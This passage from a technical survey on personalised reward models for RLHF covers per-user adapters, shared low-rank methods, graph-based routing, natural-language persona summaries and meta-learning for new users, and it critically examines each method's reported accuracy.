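| An 8-by-8 matrix between shared $A$ and $B$ | 4,096 | 8.2 kB | 8.2 GB |
| Eight user weights | 8 | 32 bytes | 32 MB |

*Aplaud* (2026) trains a separate small middle matrix for each user, while the reward model in *PARM* (2025) computes the matrix from a list of numbers representing how much the user cares about each objective.

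Storing 8.4 TB takes only one large hard drive. Computation is a bigger problem because, as with user tokens, the backbone has to run separately for each user. The most serious difficulty is that each user has to supply enough comparisons to train the adapter.

### When changing the backbone should help

For a small correction $\Delta_u$, the new reward is approximately

$$r_{\Theta_0+\Delta_u}(x,y)\approx r_{\Theta_0}(x,y)+\langle\nabla r_{\Theta_0}(x,y),\,\Delta_u\rangle.$$

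The last term multiplies each entry of the correction by the derivative of the score with respect to that entry and sums the products. An adapter is therefore much like a set of user weights on a huge number of features, one for each entry it can change. If every user's correction is a mixture of $K$ shared adapters, the last term reduces to $K$ basis reward functions, with different weights for each user.

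These derivatives can contain information that the backbone's final features have lost. An adapter should therefore do better when those features lack something the user cares about, as they apparently did in Park and colleagues' 2024 experiment.

Bose and colleagues describe a version of LoRe that changes the backbone by training one LoRA correction for all users, while each user still has only a handful of individual weights. This shared training can learn any feature that matters to many users. A private adapter adds most when a user has a taste that hardly anyone else shares, but other people's data also help least in that case, so the user must supply nearly all the evidence.

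A few comparisons cannot determine 4.19 million numbers. If a user has made 30 choices, many corrections will reproduce all of them, including some that are useless for new prompts because they reward words that happened to occur in the chosen responses. Lowering the rank doesn't remove the problem, since even a rank-1 correction to a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers.

Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this kind of overfitting in *FLoRA*, using a simulated robot that had learned to close a drawer. They fine-tuned the whole reward model on 200 generated comparisons that favoured closing the drawer from the right. The model then gave high rewards only to a narrow set of movements, and a robot trained on it avoided the left side but could end up pushing the table instead of closing the drawer. A rank-16 correction to the frozen reward model largely preserved the original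 task, and its combined score for task and style was on average 19% higher than the alternatives' scores. The correction still had far more parameters than there were comparisons, so low rank reduces overfitting but doesn't rule it out.

If the backbone is already a good population reward model, starting $B$ at zero also helps, because stopping training early then keeps a user's scores close to the population's.

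Private adapters are also useful when comparisons must stay on each person's device. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) trains one adapter per client on that client's comparisons, on top of a base model that all clients train together.

### One shared matrix and one personal matrix

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, make half of the adapter common to all users:

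$$\Theta_i=\Theta_0+BA_i.$$

The shared matrix $B$ fixes $k$ directions in which a correction can move the output. User $i$'s matrix $A_i$ determines how far each input moves the output in each direction. Training fits $B$ and all the $A_i$ jointly, using the usual reward-model loss.

Liu and colleagues bound how much reward users lose, on average, when each gets a policy trained on their estimated reward instead of their best policy. Let $\Theta_0$ have $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, and let $N$ users make $n$ comparisons each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most about

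$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}\left(\frac{d_1}{N}+d_2\right)+\sqrt{\frac{T}{N}}}.$$

$T$ measures how much of the users' true corrections lies outside the best $k$ shared directions. If $T$ is zero, a loss of $\epsilon$ requires about $k(d_1/N+d_2)/\epsilon^2$ comparisons per user. Liu and colleagues write $\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon^2$ in their summary, but the square root in their bound implies $\epsilon^2$. If $T$ is not zero, some error remains however many comparisons each user makes.

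The result assumes that the reward changes smoothly with the parameters, that the parameters are bounded, and that differences between reward functions on the sampled comparisons reflect their true differences. The users' corrections must also make real use of all $k$ directions. The result applies only to cautious policies, which maximise the lowest reward consistent with the data, and only to the $N$ users who supplied training data.

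For a square matrix, sharing $B$ can at most halve the data each person must supply. With rank 8, a matrix of size 4,096 and 1,000 users, the factor $k(d_1/N+d_2)$ is about 32,800, compared with 65,536 for independent adapters and 16.8 million for the full matrix. In the inner-product model of Park and colleagues, each user has $k$ numbers instead of $k\,d_2$, and the factor falls to about 41. Liu and colleagues describe the two requirements as similar, but that holds only when $d_2$ is small. Their model is more general, but it needs more comparisons from each user.

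They tested the method on the same five Reddit labellers as Park and colleagues, with adapters of rank 32. The best version predicted 74.65% of held-out choices with Llama 3 8B, against 73.25% for the previous best method. With the older GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. The held-out set had 6,190 comparisons, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the smaller gain could easily be chance. The best version also differed between the two base models.

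Both winning versions first trained a single adapter on everyone's choices and then trained half of it separately for each user, so the personal part again corrected a population model.

Sharing $B$ worked better than sharing $A$ for all five labellers and both backbones, although earlier work on other tasks had favoured sharing $A$. Sui and colleagues provide some support for sharing the output side. They trained separate adapters on many users' histories and looked for common output directions. They found that 32 directions, 0.8% of the total, captured 54% to 68% of the size of other users' corrections. Some of this overlap does not come from shared tastes, because directions from adapters trained on random groupings of the data also captured a substantial part, though 14 to 21 percentage points less.

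### CoPL: routing users through shared adapters

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) shares a small set of adapters among all users instead of giving each user their own. A user embedding determines which adapters the model applies.

The embeddings come from a form of collaborative filtering on a graph. Each user and each response is a node, and every comparison adds two links, a positive one from the user to the chosen response and a negative one to the rejected response. Each node starts with a random vector. A neural network then repeatedly updates each user's vector from the responses they judged, and each response's vector from the users who judged it. Suppose Ana and Ben both judged one pair, Ben and Cara both judged another, and Ana and Cara have no pair in common. Information can still pass between Ana's and Cara's vectors through Ben's. Training adjusts the network so that a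 user's vector has a larger inner product with the chosen response's vector than with the rejected one's.

The graph has no vectors for new responses, so a language model has to score the text. For user $u$, CoPL changes the language model's matrices by

$$\Delta_u=A_sB_s+\sum_{i=1}^{8}w_{u,i}\,A_iB_i.$$

All users share the first adapter. A small network takes the user embedding as input and selects one of the other eight, setting the remaining weights to zero. It selects separately in each layer, so two users can have the same selected adapter in one layer and different ones in the next.

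For a new user, CoPL finds existing users who chose some of the same responses. It uses each existing user's vector to calculate the probability of the new user's choices, then averages the vectors, giving more weight to those that make the choices more probable. In the simplest case, the weights are proportional to the probabilities. If three existing users would have made all the new user's choices with probabilities 0.72, 0.36 and 0.12, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This is Bayes' rule with the three candidates treated as equally likely beforehand. Adding a user this way requires no training, but the new user's vector always lies between those of existing users.

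Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on 10,000 simulated users, with 8 comparisons each in the two-group tests and 16 in the others. The 100 unseen users each supplied the same number of comparisons. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy for seen users, then unseen users, with a 2-billion-parameter backbone. The last row shows the results of training a separate model for each group on that group's choices for every pair.

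| Model | Short or long summaries | Two groups | Four groups | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 49.6 / 50.1 | 61.8 / 62.8 | 56.2 / 55.7 | 62.9 / 63.0 |
| VPL | 49.5 / 49.4 | 61.1 / 60.8 | 56.0 / 54.0 | 70.8 / 71.3 |
| PAL | 50.1 / 49.5 | 60.0 / 59.8 | 57.0 / 57.1 | 66.3 / 65.9 |
| CoPL | 96.6 / 96.7 | 63.8 / 63.9 | 62.6 / 61.6 | 74.9 / 75.7 |
| One model per group | 73.1 / 72.6 | 64.5 / 64.7 | 61.5 / 61.3 | – |

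CoPL does about as well on unseen users as on seen ones, but its lead in the first column is exaggerated. The task there is to tell short summaries from long ones, which is trivial, yet even a model given the user's group scored only 73%. PAL scored at about chance, though it had exceeded 90% on a similar task in its developers' own test. The low scores probably reflect how Choi and colleagues trained the other models rather than a limit of the methods.

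In the second test, one group valued helpfulness and the other honesty. On pairs where the groups disagreed, CoPL predicted 56.9% of seen users' choices, compared with 49.9% for the population model. On pairs where the groups agreed, CoPL's accuracy was 3 points lower than the population model's.

Most of the improvement came from the graph. When Choi and colleagues replaced the graph's embeddings with ordinary learned ones, accuracy in the four-group test fell from 62.6% to 56.8%. Choosing an adapter for each user contributed very little in this test, since accuracy fell only to 62.3% when they replaced the mixture with a single adapter and gave the model the embedding as an extra token.

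For new users in the same test, the weighted average scored 61.6%, while fitting a vector to each user's 16 comparisons by gradient descent scored 59.2%. Drawing on similar users evidently protected against overfitting. But this requires having similar users in the data, and accuracy for the smaller group fell when the helpfulness and honesty groups were split 9 to 1.

The graph also depends on users judging the same pairs. In the two-group test, about three users judged each pair on average. Accuracy fell with only 5,000 users but recovered when each user made twice as many comparisons, which restored the overlap. Choi and colleagues suggest linking responses with similar text when users have no pairs in common.

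They also trained separate reward models for individual users, using the graph's predictions as labels for all of the roughly 26,000 pairs. In the two-group test, these labels were 85% accurate, but the resulting models predicted only 58.1% of choices correctly, fewer than the population model. Choi and colleagues blame errors in the labels, which a separate model can't average out using other users' data.

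### Writing comparisons straight into the weights

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, use a fixed formula to compute a user's correction from that user's comparisons. They were responding to a weakness of reward models that read past comparisons in the prompt. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those comparisons changed only 14% of the models' initially correct predictions, although the swapped labels described someone with the opposite tastes.

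Their method, P-TTT, changes one matrix in each of several layers. Let $h_j^+$ and $h_j^-$ be the vectors that enter the matrix at the end of the chosen and rejected responses in comparison $j$. The user's matrix is

$$\Theta_u=\Theta_0+\eta\,v\Big(\sum_j(h_j^+-h_j^-)\Big)^{\!\top},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $v$ is a shared vector derived from the layer that produces the final score. For example, if the user chose a response with vector (2, 0) over one with vector (0, 1), the difference is (2, −1). A new response with vector (1, 0) then has $2\eta v$ added to its output, while one with vector (0, 1) has $\eta v$ subtracted. Responses that resemble the user's past choices therefore move in the direction of $v$, and swapping every label reverses the correction exactly.

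The correction has rank 1 however many comparisons the user makes, because $v$ is always the same. The system needs to store only the sum, and each new comparison adds a term to it. Training adjusts the shared parameters so that the corrected model predicts further choices by the same users. Since the sum can't be tuned to fit each choice perfectly, it has much less scope to overfit than an adapter trained by gradient descent. P-TTT was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best competing methods.

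### Generated and assembled adapters

A second network, called a hypernetwork, can also produce the adapter. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one to convert a description of the user and some of their past texts into all the entries of $A$ and $B$. Producing an adapter for a new user this way was 33 times faster than training one, and the results were slightly better on average. Training the hypernetwork on more varied users improved accuracy, but adding more users of the same kinds hardly helped. *MTA* (2025) instead merges the adapters of the two existing users who most resemble the new one, then trains the result further.

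Both methods learn from what users wrote or did, not from choices between responses. The method of Sui and colleagues does the same. It trains only eight numbers per user and beat private adapters with 4.19 million on all 12 of their measures. It also personalises by using the user's history to select which shared adapters the model applies. It is not yet known whether these results carry over to comparisons, which contain much less information than a user's own texts.

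Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use comparisons to assemble a policy rather than a reward model. They train one adapter for each of 16 to 29 measures of quality, then fit a Bradley–Terry model to a user's choices to estimate a weight for each measure. The prior favours no measure over another. They mix the adapters using the posterior mean of the weights, so a user who has made no choices gets an equal mixture.

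After 100 comparisons, simulated users preferred their own mixture to the equally weighted one in 92% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. The same language model made the choices and judged the results. In a more direct test of personalisation, Shen and colleagues compared the two users' mixtures in each of six pairs of simulated users, and each user preferred the mixture fitted to their own choices.

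The prior made the weights vary less between samples of comparisons, but users often preferred the text from a version without it. More accurate weights also don't guarantee a better mixture, because mixing adapters is not the same as mixing rewards. Shen and colleagues average the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately, which can cancel a correction that both adapters make. In one dimension, adapters with $A=B=1$ and $A=B=-1$ both make a correction of 1, but averaging their factors gives a correction of 0 × 0 = 0.

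## Describing a user's preferences in words, 2025 to 2026

A user's vector or adapter works only with the model it belongs to, and people can't read it. Since 2025, several groups have replaced it with a short description of the user in ordinary language, which the reward model takes as input along with the prompt and response. P-RLHF had already allowed a policy to take as input what users wrote about themselves. In the newer methods, a language model writes the description from the user's past choices, much as the encoders of 2024 turned those choices into vectors.

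### Training the writer of the description

The obvious approach is to ask a language model for a summary, but the summary may leave out whatever determines the person's choices. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained the summariser to avoid this. Their method, PLUS (preference learning using summarization), repeats four steps:

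1. The summariser reads two to four of a user's past comparisons and writes a description $z$, usually of less than 50 words.
2. The reward model reads $z$ and scores the two responses in another of the user's comparisons.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the summariser more likely to write descriptions that led to good predictions.
4. The reward model learns from the same descriptions by minimising the usual loss,

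$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c,z)-r(x,y_r,z)\big).$$

The summariser's reward in step 3 is the negative of this loss. Suppose a user chose a response about cats over one about dogs. If the description "likes cats" produces a reward gap of 2, the summariser's reward is −0.13. If "likes short facts" produces no gap, the reward is −0.69. Reinforcement learning is necessary because the summariser chooses discrete words, and a gradient can't pass through those choices.

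An earlier method, *RLPF* (2024), also rewarded summaries that led to correct predictions but kept the predictor frozen. PLUS needs to train both the summariser and the reward model. On simulated users who valued either helpfulness or honesty, accuracy was 69.4% with both trained, 59.9% with only the reward model trained and 53.5% with only the summariser trained. Descriptions by GPT-4o, a much larger model, gave 59.3%. With four qualities instead of two, PLUS was only one or two points better than with GPT-4o's descriptions.

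### New topics and new people

The table gives the pairwise accuracy, in per cent, of a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters. In the last row, the model receives the preferences assigned to the simulated users or, for PRISM, the participants' survey ratings of what matters to them.

| Model | Two qualities | Four qualities | New animals | PRISM, seen users | PRISM, unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
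| Population model | 58.1 | 52.7 | 49.5 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| VPL | 58.4 | 55.3 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| Past choices in the prompt | 59.6 | 57.3 | 72.5 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Untrained summariser | 59.9 | 56.4 | 85.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| PLUS | 69.4 | 61.8 | 93.7 | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| Stated preferences | 69.0 | 71.4 | 100 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

In the "new animals" test, the training users liked either cats or dogs and the test users liked birds or rabbits. A description can name the new animal. VPL had been perfect on cats and dogs but fell below chance on birds and rabbits, presumably because its vectors only separated cats from dogs.

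Nam and colleagues report a 25% improvement over the best earlier personalised reward model for new users and topics. The closest match in their results is 93.7% for PLUS against 72.5% for a model with past choices in its prompt, a gap of 21 points, or 29% in relative terms. The untrained summariser accounts for 13 of those points, so most of the gain came from using a description at all. The test was also easy for a description, because one word can state the whole preference.

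The results for real people are much weaker. PLUS was 3 points better than the population model on new conversations with PRISM users seen in training, but 3 points worse on unseen users. Another population model, which predicts a range of scores for each response regardless of who is judging, did best on unseen users with 65.3%. Nam and colleagues suggest that 1,000 training users are too few for such varied preferences.

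They nevertheless found that the descriptions helped GPT-4o write for unseen users. GPT-4o answered new prompts from 308 PRISM participants with and without each person's description, and the personalised answer won 72% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4.1. The answers were judged by a reward model given the participants' survey ratings, not by the participants themselves. A model of this kind predicted unseen users' real choices with only 62.3% accuracy, no better than the population model. Many of the descriptions include a preference for detailed, balanced answers, which most people might like. The experiment did not test GPT-4o with somebody else's description, which would have shown how much of the 72% was due to personalisation.

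### Checking a persona against past choices

Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, requires no training. It builds a prompt for a language model that acts as the judge, in three steps. First, the model predicts which response the user preferred in each past comparison and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction, repeats this on ten random subsets of the comparisons, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the user's choices in comparisons it held back. Second, the model turns these explanations into a persona, a short description of the user. Third, the method adds the persona to the prompt and searches in the same way for the past comparisons that are most useful as examples.

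The check is weak when a user has made few choices. For example, if the method holds back four comparisons and each of the ten sets of explanations predicts at random, there is still a 48% chance that at least one set predicts all four correctly.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on their filtered comparisons from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two sizes of Llama.

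| Method | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no user information | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Persona | 57.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Examples | 55.1 | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Persona and examples | 57.9 | 62.0 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| The same, with the 70B model's instructions for writing personas | 61.6 | – | 55.2 | – |
| VPL | 54.9 | – | 58.2 | – |
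| Fine-tuned population model | 68.3 | 71.5 | 64.3 | 63.5 |

The persona alone did not improve the larger judge, whose gains came entirely from the examples. The persona did help the smaller judge on Arena, though the 95% intervals there extend about 4 points either way. VPL's vectors beat the best prompt on PRISM, and the vector methods were ahead on both datasets with a 3-billion-parameter backbone.

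A population model trained on thousands of comparisons from the same two datasets beat every prompted judge by at least 5 points. The judges had no such training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of personalisation. But adding personas to the population model's input changed its accuracy by little more than a point in either direction.

### Writing criteria before scoring

In *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the reward model writes a new analysis of the user's preferences for each prompt instead of using a fixed persona. It reads the prompt and three of the user's past choices, describes what the user probably wants, lists weighted criteria, and scores each response against them. For one PRISM participant who asked for music recommendations, the weights were 30 for helpfulness, 20 for factual accuracy and 10 for creativity. When the same person asked whether people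 are responsible for immoral acts, the model left out creativity and included openness to philosophical discussion with a weight of 15.

Training has three stages. The model first imitates filtered examples written by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then gives it one point for scoring the chosen response higher, plus up to half a point for an analysis that covers the user's stated preferences. The model does not see these preferences, so it has to infer them from past choices. The last stage uses increasingly difficult pairs and rewards only correct predictions.

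Because the analysis varies between attempts, averaging several attempts makes the score more reliable. P-GenRM can also borrow from similar users. It converts the written analyses into vectors, sorts users into 50 groups, and finds the new user's closest neighbours within the nearest group. The final score of a response $y$ is

$$s(y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m}s_a(y)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}s'_b(y),$$

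where the $s_a$ come from $m$ attempts with the user's own history and the $s'_b$ from the histories of $n$ similar users. Both averages count equally, so the neighbours can overrule the user. If the user's own scores average 8 for one response and 7 for another, and the neighbours' average 6 and 7.5, the second response wins by 14.5 to 14.

| Model, 8B | Arena (%) | PRISM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | 67.2 | 63.3 |
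| Population model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM, one attempt | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| 16 attempts | 73.9 | 66.7 |
| 8 attempts and 8 similar users | 74.9 | 67.4 |
| 32 attempts | 75.6 | 67.7 |
| 16 attempts and 8 similar users | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| 16 attempts and 16 similar users | 72.6 | 64.6 |
| 8 similar users only | 66.9 | 57.7 |

P-GenRM beat the population model on both datasets, by 5.5 and 2 points with a single attempt. Replacing half of the user's own 16 attempts with scores from similar users gained only about a point, within the standard errors of up to 1.9 points on Arena and 0.9 on PRISM. The gain disappeared with 16 similar users, and using only similar users' scores did worse than the population model.

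The user's own history mattered much more. On Arena, P-GenRM scored 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5% with one, two, three and four past choices. With fewer than three, P-GenRM was less accurate than a population model. The 8-point jump from two to three is surprisingly large given that a fourth choice added nothing, so the experiment would be worth repeating on another dataset.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well P-GenRM generalises to LaMP-QA, a set of questions from the Stack Exchange websites. Its ranking of six language models had an average correlation of 0.638 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.619 for a judge with 235 billion parameters. With only six models, this difference is equivalent to swapping two neighbours in the ranking for one of three subject areas. The test also ranks language models over a whole subject area, so it provides little evidence about whether a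 reward model can predict an individual's taste.

### When a persona summary helps

*Personalized RewardBench* uses LaMP-QA to test individual predictions. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user and has a hidden list of points the user wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses to each question, and was told to cover these points in the chosen one and avoid them in the rejected one. Human raters scored how well the responses met the user's needs on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the chosen ones about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

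The two responses in each pair are supposed to be equally good in general, but the raters found the rejected ones 0.4 to 0.7 points less helpful. Classifiers that used only style, such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the" and "of", identified the chosen response 61% to 65% of the time.

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in the main test, between 72% and 76% across the three subject areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67% to 74% and GPT-5.1 65% to 71%. None of these models received any information about the user, so the scores measure general judgement rather than the ability to personalise. When Gemini 3 Flash also received the hidden list of the user's criteria, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. Inferring a user's criteria is evidently harder for it than applying them.

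Adding ten of the user's earlier questions to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Using a separate model trained to infer the user's likely criteria from those questions usually restored the lost accuracy, and often raised it above the level reached with no history.

The same benchmark tested persona summaries, which a language model wrote from each user's past questions. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three subject areas.

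| Method | 3B, no persona | 3B, persona | 8B, no persona | 8B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| GPO | 64.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 56.3 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
| PAL | 58.6 | 52.7 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 59.9 |

With the 8B backbone, the persona improved 12 of the 15 combinations of method and subject, but the largest gains were for PAL, which had performed at chance without it. With the 3B backbone, the persona improved only five. The highest average, 70.4%, came from the 3B Bradley–Terry model without a persona. Past questions show a person's interests but not which of two answers they would pick, so these personas were based on less informative data than those of PLUS or the original SynthesizeMe.

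### Words compared with vectors

Anyone can check a description such as "prefers practical suggestions over lengthy explanations", but a vector's entries have no fixed meaning. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit their descriptions, but they did not test whether an edit changes the scores as the user intends. It might not, because a reward model can give a sentence less weight than the user expects. Wang and colleagues similarly found that, with past choices in the prompt, swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels changed few predictions. Changing a user weight has an exact effect on the score, but the user may not know what the weight stands for.

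Any language model can read a description, so one written by one model can be used with another. Ryan and colleagues found that prompts built by a 3-billion-parameter Llama improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions. In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a summariser with the DPO loss and used its descriptions with commercial models they could not modify. The descriptions generally improved the responses and shortened the text about the user by up to a factor of ten. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 0.8 to 8.7 points, depending on the task and the model that reads the description.

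PLUS descriptions of users' preferences raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting unseen PRISM users' choices from 65.9% to 72.1%, but GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.4% with or without them.

A fifty-word description of a user's preferences takes up a few hundred bytes, far less than an adapter. But, as with user tokens, the backbone has to run separately for each user when it scores the same response for several users. This matters less when each response is written for one user, because each response then needs only one run.

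Writing an analysis before each score is much slower than outputting a number directly, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is slower. P-GenRM took 14 minutes to score the Arena test set on eight GPUs, and 23 minutes when it used 16 attempts and eight similar users.

New choices can also make a description out of date. Liu and colleagues' summariser updates the old description using only the latest choices, so it does not have to process the whole history again. Its training rewards descriptions that remain useful after such an update.

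Fitted weights can capture a preference that nobody has named, such as the liking for alliteration that Barreto and colleagues gave some of their simulated users. A written description can include such a preference only if the summariser detects it. This may be why examples worked better than personas for SynthesizeMe's larger judge.

People's descriptions of themselves seem to leave out even more than personas inferred from their choices. In a test on part of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues found that participants' self-descriptions raised o3's accuracy from 62.4% to 63.2%, while inferred personas raised it to 64.0%. Vectors have a different weakness, as VPL's failure with birds and rabbits illustrates.

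A summariser can write a plausible description that isn't true of the user. In the PLUS experiments, the untrained summariser wrote that a simulated user liked short, factual information, although that user's only preference was for one kind of pet. Training discourages such mistakes only when they make predictions worse.

Ryan and colleagues checked their personas against what PRISM participants had said they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged 56% of the 70B model's personas a strong match for the right person, but it also judged 46% to 47% a strong match for someone chosen at random. Most of the apparent accuracy therefore came from statements that would fit many people. A badly fitted user vector can be just as wrong, but a written persona is easier to mistake for an accurate description of the user.

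## Learning to adapt to new users from a few comparisons, 2022 to 2026

A new user's first few comparisons have to determine the personal part of a reward model, whether it is a vector, an adapter or a description. PReF and LoRe train their shared functions to fit the users seen in training as well as possible, and adapt to new users afterwards. Meta-learning, which FSPO applied to the policy, instead simulates adapting to new users throughout training.

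### An inner loop and an outer loop

Each training step treats a seen user as though they were new and splits their comparisons into two parts. The inner loop starts from weights $w_0$ that all users share and takes one or a few steps of gradient descent on the first part:

$$w_u=w_0-a\,\nabla L_u^{\text{first}}(w_0).$$

The outer loop measures how well the adapted weights predict the second part, and changes the starting weights to reduce that loss:

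$$w_0\leftarrow w_0-b\,\nabla_{w_0}\sum_u L_u^{\text{second}}(w_u).$$

Chelsea Finn and colleagues published this scheme in 2017 as model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML.

Suppose a model has one weight for detail and one for warmth, both starting at 0.5. A user picks a response that scores 2 higher on detail and 1 lower on warmth, so $\Delta=(2,-1)$. The reward gap is 0.5, and the model gives this choice a probability of 62%. With a step size of 0.5, one inner step changes the weights by

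$$a\,\big(1-\sigma(w_0^\top\Delta)\big)\,\Delta=0.5\times0.378\times(2,-1)\approx(0.38,\,-0.19).$$

The new weights are 0.88 and 0.31, and the probability rises to 81%. If the user had picked the other response, the choice would have been more surprising and the step larger, giving weights of −0.12 and 0.81.

Suppose that in a second comparison, the same user prefers a response that scores 1 higher on both detail and warmth. Ordinary training on this choice would raise both starting weights equally. The outer loop raises the weight for warmth, which the inner step can't learn from the first choice, about 1.5 times as much as the weight for detail. A higher starting weight for detail would make the user's first choice less surprising, so the inner step would raise that weight less, cancelling part of the increase.

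### From robot tasks to people

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, combined MAML with the Bradley–Terry loss so that people would have to answer fewer questions when training a robot. Their model adapted to different tasks, such as closing a window in a simulator, rather than different users, and each comparison was between two short clips of movement. An earlier method had needed up to 50,000 computer-generated comparisons for some of these tasks. After training on ten tasks, their reward model generally matched its performance on six new ones with a twentieth as many comparisons.

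Whenever new comparisons arrived, the researchers returned to the learned starting point and adapted again to all the comparisons so far, which worked better than continuing from the latest parameters.

Two problems appeared when real people gave the answers. The pairs the method ranked as most informative often looked identical to them, so Hejna and Sadigh let people skip questions. The starting point could also bias the model too strongly toward earlier tasks. In a door-closing test, it encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, although hitting the door with its arm would have closed it. Similarly, a starting point learned from other users could bias the model toward their tastes when a new user's tastes are unusual.

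### Meta Reward Modeling

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the two loops to basis reward functions. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), models each user's reward as a weighted sum of two functions, computed from the features of a pretrained reward model. The inner loop changes only the user's two weights, in one step. The outer loop changes the starting weights and the functions themselves.

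MRM also gives more weight to users it fits badly. If $L_u$ is a user's loss after adaptation, the outer loop minimises

$$\sum_u \sigma\!\left(\frac{L_u-\tau}{\gamma}\right)L_u,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ separates the harder half of the users in the batch from the easier half. With $\gamma=0.5$ and two users whose losses are 0.9 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.7 and the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the contrast sharper. The risk is that a user who answers carelessly also has a high loss, so some of the extra attention goes to noise. When Cai and colleagues concentrated on the hardest 10% of users instead of the hardest half, overall accuracy fell and even the worst-served users did no better.

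MRM was tested on 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 Reddit labellers, half of them unseen, and each test was repeated with 20 random splits. Each seen Reddit labeller supplied 100 or 150 training comparisons, and each unseen one supplied 50. The table shows percentage accuracy for unseen users.

| Model | PRISM | Reddit, 100 | Reddit, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
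| GPO | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| MRM | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| MRM, newer features | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

The last row uses a newer pretrained reward model than most competing methods did, so the row above it is the fairer comparison. In that row, MRM beats the population model by 0.7 points on PRISM and by 1.2 to 1.3 points on Reddit.

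The learned starting point accounts for much of this. Without meta-learning, accuracy on unseen PRISM users was 63.1%, about a point below the population model. Without the emphasis on hard-to-fit users, it was 64.5%, which cut the lead over the population model to 0.3 points, less than the variation between splits.

Every method became more accurate as unseen users supplied more comparisons, and MRM was the most accurate at every number tested. LoRe improved noticeably only with more comparisons. But a lead with very few comparisons could come from a better starting point rather than better adaptation.

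MRM's small inner step is a reason to suspect this. Cai and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser whose first step changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. On PRISM the learning rate is 0.001, so one step changes each user weight by about 0.001. A change that small can reverse only predictions that were almost tied, unless the starting weights are also tiny or the two functions nearly cancel.

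### The users served worst

Average accuracy can hide users for whom the model works badly, so Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the unseen users with the lowest scores. The last column of the table gives the calculated scores that luck alone would produce if the model were 65% accurate for every user and each had nine test comparisons.

| PRISM users | MRM | No emphasis on hard users | No meta-learning | Luck alone |
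|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9 | 37.2 | 36.1 | 37 |
| Worst 20% | 43.9 | 43.5 | 41.9 | 42 |
| Worst 50% | 53.2 | 52.7 | 51.4 | 53 |

Another version of the PRISM test, by Lee, Kweon and colleagues, has an average of about nine test comparisons per user. If the number was similar here, luck explains nearly all of the low scores, so they are not evidence that the model gets some group's tastes backwards. With more comparisons per user, luck would explain less.

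MRM also did best for the worst-served 10% of Reddit labellers, though that is only four of the 40. Each of them has more than a thousand test comparisons, so their low scores reflect real differences.

### Group Preference Optimization

A network can also learn to perform the whole inner loop in a single pass. In *Group Preference Optimization*, or GPO (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023), a language model first turns each prompt-response pair into a vector. A separate transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, takes some of these vectors with a group's scores and others without, and predicts the missing scores. Each training step picks a group at random, hides a random portion of its scores and trains the network to predict them. As in MAML, training rehearses adaptation, but the network learns its own rule for it instead of adapting by gradient descent.

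The transformer receives each vector and its score as one unit, with no information about order, so shuffling a group's examples does not change the predictions. Each prediction depends on the scored examples but not on the other unscored responses.

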